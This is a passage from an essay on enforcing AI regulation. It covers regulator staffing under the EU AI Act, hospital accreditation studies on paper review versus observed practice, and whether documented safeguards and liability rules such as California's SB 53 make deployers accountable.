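The EU's AI Act also requires each country to give its enforcement authorities adequate money, equipment and staff, including permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on these resources every two years. Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives countries more time, but this will help only if they use it to recruit specialists, and the authorities will be competing for them with the companies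 they supervise.

An enforcer can check its own performance as a deployer would, by having a second person re-examine a sample of its reviews. The Comptroller did essentially this in New York, and a sample of 32 companies was enough to reveal the problem. An authority that did this every year would not need to wait for an outside auditor to find such problems.

### Paperwork and liability

A common objection to all these methods is that they reward organisations for producing documents. An assessor can read a policy in an hour, but needs data and more time to find out whether anyone follows it. Evidence from ordinary hospital accreditation lends this objection some support. In the *BMJ*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared about 4,400 US hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at hospitals with private accreditation, mostly from the Joint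 Commission, and 10.6% at hospitals that only state inspectors had reviewed. The researchers did not count the difference as statistically significant. Both groups were inspected, so the study shows only that private accreditation adds little to a state review.

Inspectors may have more effect when they watch people at work than when they examine files, at least while they are there. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, studied unannounced Joint Commission visits to hospitals. Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small and its cause uncertain, but it suggests that staff took a little more care while they were being watched and then relaxed. A programme for inspecting AI deployments that examined files once every few years would have almost none of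 this effect.

The usual reply to the objection is that documents make it possible to hold people liable later. Someone who has signed a statement that a system passed its tests cannot easily claim that testing was someone else's job. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so even a framework written to look good can be used against the company. This kind of liability also costs the state little until something goes wrong, which makes it attractive where inspectors are scarce.

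But the prospect of liability also gives organisations a reason not to measure how well their safeguards work. A hospital that measures its reviewers' catch rate and gets 40% has created evidence against itself that would not otherwise exist. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC treated the failure to test and to track false matches as part of the violation. If regulators consistently did the same, not measuring would offer much less protection. People who suffer harm would still have to find out that an AI system was involved, and compensation for a missed case of sepsis would not undo the harm.

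The reply also works only for records that could be proved false. The US Justice Department's statement that officials "relied on DOJ AI governance practices" is too vague for an investigator to disprove. But if a benefits office recorded that its reviewers had caught 54 of 72 planted errors in the spring, a certifier or inspector could ask for the 72 cases and recheck a dozen of them in an afternoon.
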